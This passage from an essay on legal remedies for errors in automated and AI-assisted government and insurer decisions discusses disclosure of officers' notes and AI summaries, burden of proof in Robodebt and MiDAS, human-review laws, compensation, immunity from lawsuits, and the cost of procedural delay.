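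The Canadian department now gives more people the reasons for its refusals. According to the Government of Canada's *Explaining application refusals*, it began sending officers' notes to applicants for temporary residence in July 2025, and most people refused permanent residence have also received them since 26 May 2026. The notes may be incomplete, so the department advises people who go to court to state that they have not received the reasons, so that the court can request the full version.

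Researchers could use the ten-month gap between the two dates to check whether successful challenges became more common among temporary applicants than among people refused permanent residence, who did not yet get notes. If they did, the notes probably helped people find errors. Independent experts could also check a random sample of refusals from both groups to see whether officers made fewer mistakes once they knew applicants would read their notes.

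Asylum applicants in Britain receive reasons for a refusal but do not see the AI summary used in the decision. In March 2026 Open Rights Group published a legal opinion by three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, who concluded that this secrecy is probably unlawful. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, the barristers argue that fairness entitles applicants to know that AI is used, and how, and to see its output. They consider the case for disclosure strongest for interview summaries, because applicants are well placed to correct them.

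The barristers also argue that the Home Office may have a duty to investigate the tools' accuracy and possible bias before relying on them, and to consider whether other methods would save as much time. A caseworker who relies on a summary instead of the full evidence could make an unlawful decision by overlooking something important.

A group that campaigns against the tools commissioned the opinion, which is not a court ruling. Seven months later, in October, the Home Office was still not telling applicants about the tools. An applicant could ask a court to settle the question, but few have reason to sue over a summary they do not know exists.

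### Who has to prove the case

Robodebt put the burden of proof on people who often no longer had their payslips. After Deanna Amato's test case in 2019, the Australian government said it would gather evidence such as payslips before raising a debt. The change in conduct was one of the clearest in any of these cases because it stopped the department from issuing debts based on income averages alone.

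In an invented example, an agency suspects 1,000 people of owing A$2,000 each, but 300 of them owe nothing. If people have to disprove the debt and 40% of those 300 still have their payslips, 180 false debts remain, worth A$360,000. Now suppose the agency has to prove each debt from employers' records, which are accurate but cover only 80% of the real debts. The false debts disappear, but the agency fails to recover 140 real ones, worth A$280,000.

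The agency would collect A$640,000 less in total, and more than half of that is money it had no right to. If the agency judged the new rule by revenue, it would conclude that the rule was very expensive.

A legal burden of proof protects people only if it is enforced. Michigan law required proof of intent to find fraud, but the state unemployment agency's software made fraud findings without that proof until claimants sued.

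Making the institution prove everything would not suit asylum or visa applications, because applicants usually know more about their own lives than officials do. A narrower rule could leave applicants to prove their claim but require the institution to show the source of any fact it uses against them. The Home Office would then have had to produce the Moroccan country note before refusing the woman who had fled her husband. The Canadian department would have had to show where Adé's application mentioned wiring control circuits. The rule would not help when a summary leaves something out, because there would be no false statement to trace.

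### Requiring a human decision

Since January 2025, California law has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional has to decide, and any AI tool must take account of the patient's own medical history instead of relying only on group data. A tool that predicted the length of a nursing-home stay purely from data on similar patients would break this rule. The law does little for people in Medicare Advantage plans, however, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans.

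California already required a qualified professional to make these denials before it passed the new law. Cigna's bulk denials showed that such a requirement can be easy to satisfy. Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest impact levels, and the officer who refused Adé would apparently have met that requirement too.

A stronger duty would specify what the reviewer must do, such as open the original file and write down the fact that decided the case. The institution could then check a sample of those facts against the files. This would take more work than requiring a signature, but it would make it harder for a reviewer to approve a batch of denials without reading them.

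No published study appears to compare wrong denials before and after the Californian law took effect. A study could take random samples of denials from 2024 and 2026 by the same insurers in California and in a state without such a law. Independent doctors would judge the denials without knowing the state or the year. A larger fall in wrong denials in California would suggest that the law worked. Insurers' own denial rates would be weaker evidence, since they also change when doctors request different treatments.

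### What victims received, and when

Compensation can repair some of the harm and give an institution a reason not to repeat it. Payments in the welfare cases varied greatly.

| Scheme | Number harmed | Compensation | Average per person or finding | Years from the start of the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | 43,928 uncontested fraud findings reversed | $20 million settlement, in addition to refunds | $455 | 9 |
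| Robodebt, 2020 settlement | 381,000 people | A$112 million, in addition to refunds | A$294 | 5 |
| Robodebt, 2025 settlement | The same group | A further A$475 million | A$1,247 | 10 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About 26,000 parents by one count | At least €30,000 each, including money they had repaid | At least €30,000 | About 15, from the first wrongful accusations in 2005 |

The averages for Michigan and Australia are what each person harmed would have received from an equal split, but the money was not split equally. The Michigan settlement covered only people from whom the agency had taken money, and part of the settlement went to lawyers. Even so, the Michigan average of $455 is very little compared with the $18,824 penalty one claimant faced.

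The refunds in Australia were much larger than the compensation. The government repaid about A$751 million and cancelled the remaining debts. But a refund only returns money the person should never have lost. It doesn't compensate someone who missed rent payments because of a false debt, or the families of those who took their own lives.

The Dutch government chose a flat minimum payment so that parents would not have to prove each loss, which made it easier for those without records to get help. The lack of individual proof also helps explain why payments went to people who, according to NRC's sources, were not really victims. €30,000 could still be far too little for a family that had lost its home or custody of its children, so the government also had to offer a slower individual assessment.

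Compensation encourages an institution to prevent errors only if the institution pays for enough of them. In the worked example, applicants without lawyers get 4.5% of errors overturned. If each wrong refusal costs the applicant $5,000 and the institution compensates only those who win, it would have to pay each winner about $110,000 to bear the full cost of its errors. Courts rarely award one person so much more than that person lost.

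Class actions come closer to that result by including people who never appealed. But the payments arrive late, and taxpayers fund them. The ministers who introduced Robodebt had been out of government for more than three years when Australia agreed to the larger settlement.

### Immunity from lawsuits

Some people cannot claim damages at all. Under *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), US prosecutors have absolute immunity from federal civil rights lawsuits over how they present a case, even when they act in bad faith. The Supreme Court feared that frequent lawsuits by convicted defendants would otherwise keep prosecutors from doing their job properly.

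Filing a brief is part of that work, so a defendant like Kyle Kjoller would have little chance of winning damages for invented citations. In *Van de Kamp v. Goldstein* (2009), the Court extended the immunity to some failures of supervision and training, so it would probably protect supervisors in Nevada County even if they urged staff to use AI without teaching them how. That leaves sanctions and professional discipline, which depend on a judge or a state bar choosing to act.

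Government agencies have their own protections. Federal courts generally cannot order a US state to pay compensation from its treasury for past wrongs, which is one reason claimants ask for an order to stop a practice instead. Michigan's claimants went to the state courts and spent years arguing over whether they could claim damages. The state's Supreme Court ruled narrowly in their favour in July 2022, and the government agreed to settle three months later.

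The law is also stricter with companies than with the US government when they give false information. Jake Moffatt won his money back because Air Canada's chatbot had misled him. A person misled by a federal agency's chatbot usually could not bring the same kind of claim, because Congress has barred people from suing the government for negligent misrepresentation.

Relying on official advice does not create a right to benefits either. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a man lost six months of disability payments after following wrong advice from a government employee. The Supreme Court held that bad advice could not oblige the government to pay money Congress had not authorised. An agency that replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot therefore takes on less financial risk than an airline that does the same.

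### The cost of delay

Institutions reply that extra duties slow decisions, and that waiting harms applicants too. Moosapeta and Shank (2026), in *Canada’s immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy*, report that the department hopes AI will shorten processing times, among other benefits. Even a refugee whose claim eventually succeeds may be unable to bring their children to safety until the decision arrives.

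The objection has some force, because a duty to let people correct AI errors can add more waiting time than it saves. Suppose the Home Office gave 10,000 applicants two weeks to correct their AI summaries. If this delayed every decision by two weeks, the applicants would wait an extra 20,000 weeks in total. If it prevented 100 wrong refusals that would each have taken a year to overturn, it would save only 5,200 weeks. But without the duty, some of those 100 people might never have got their refusals overturned, and the government could have sent them back to danger.

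Much of this delay is avoidable, because asylum claims often wait a long time between the interview and the decision. If the Home Office sent the summary straight after the interview, the applicant could correct it while waiting.

Caputo uses the term "scrutability tax" for the delay, cost and defensive paperwork that build up as courts and legislatures add procedures. He proposes applying more of the legal requirements to the AI system as a whole and fewer to each decision. An agency would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and some updates would require a new process before they took effect. If a dossier cost $500,000 and covered a million decisions, it would add 50 cents to the cost of each decision. An individual written explanation would add ten times as much if it cost $5.

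But an applicant cannot learn from a dossier that their own summary leaves out an arrest. A dossier is better suited to finding faults that recur across many files, such as the missing diagnosis in Arkansas. To find an error in a single file, somebody still has to compare the output with the facts.

The Home Office could test the duty to share summaries by randomly choosing which applicants receive theirs after the interview. Independent experts would then check a sample of decisions from both groups, including refusals that nobody appealed, without knowing who had received a summary. The department would also record how long each claim took and how many applicants needed an interpreter or adviser to make corrections. If applicants who saw their summaries received fewer wrong refusals and waited no longer, delay would not justify withholding the summaries. If few applicants could use them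 without help, the department would need to pay for advisers or check the summaries itself.
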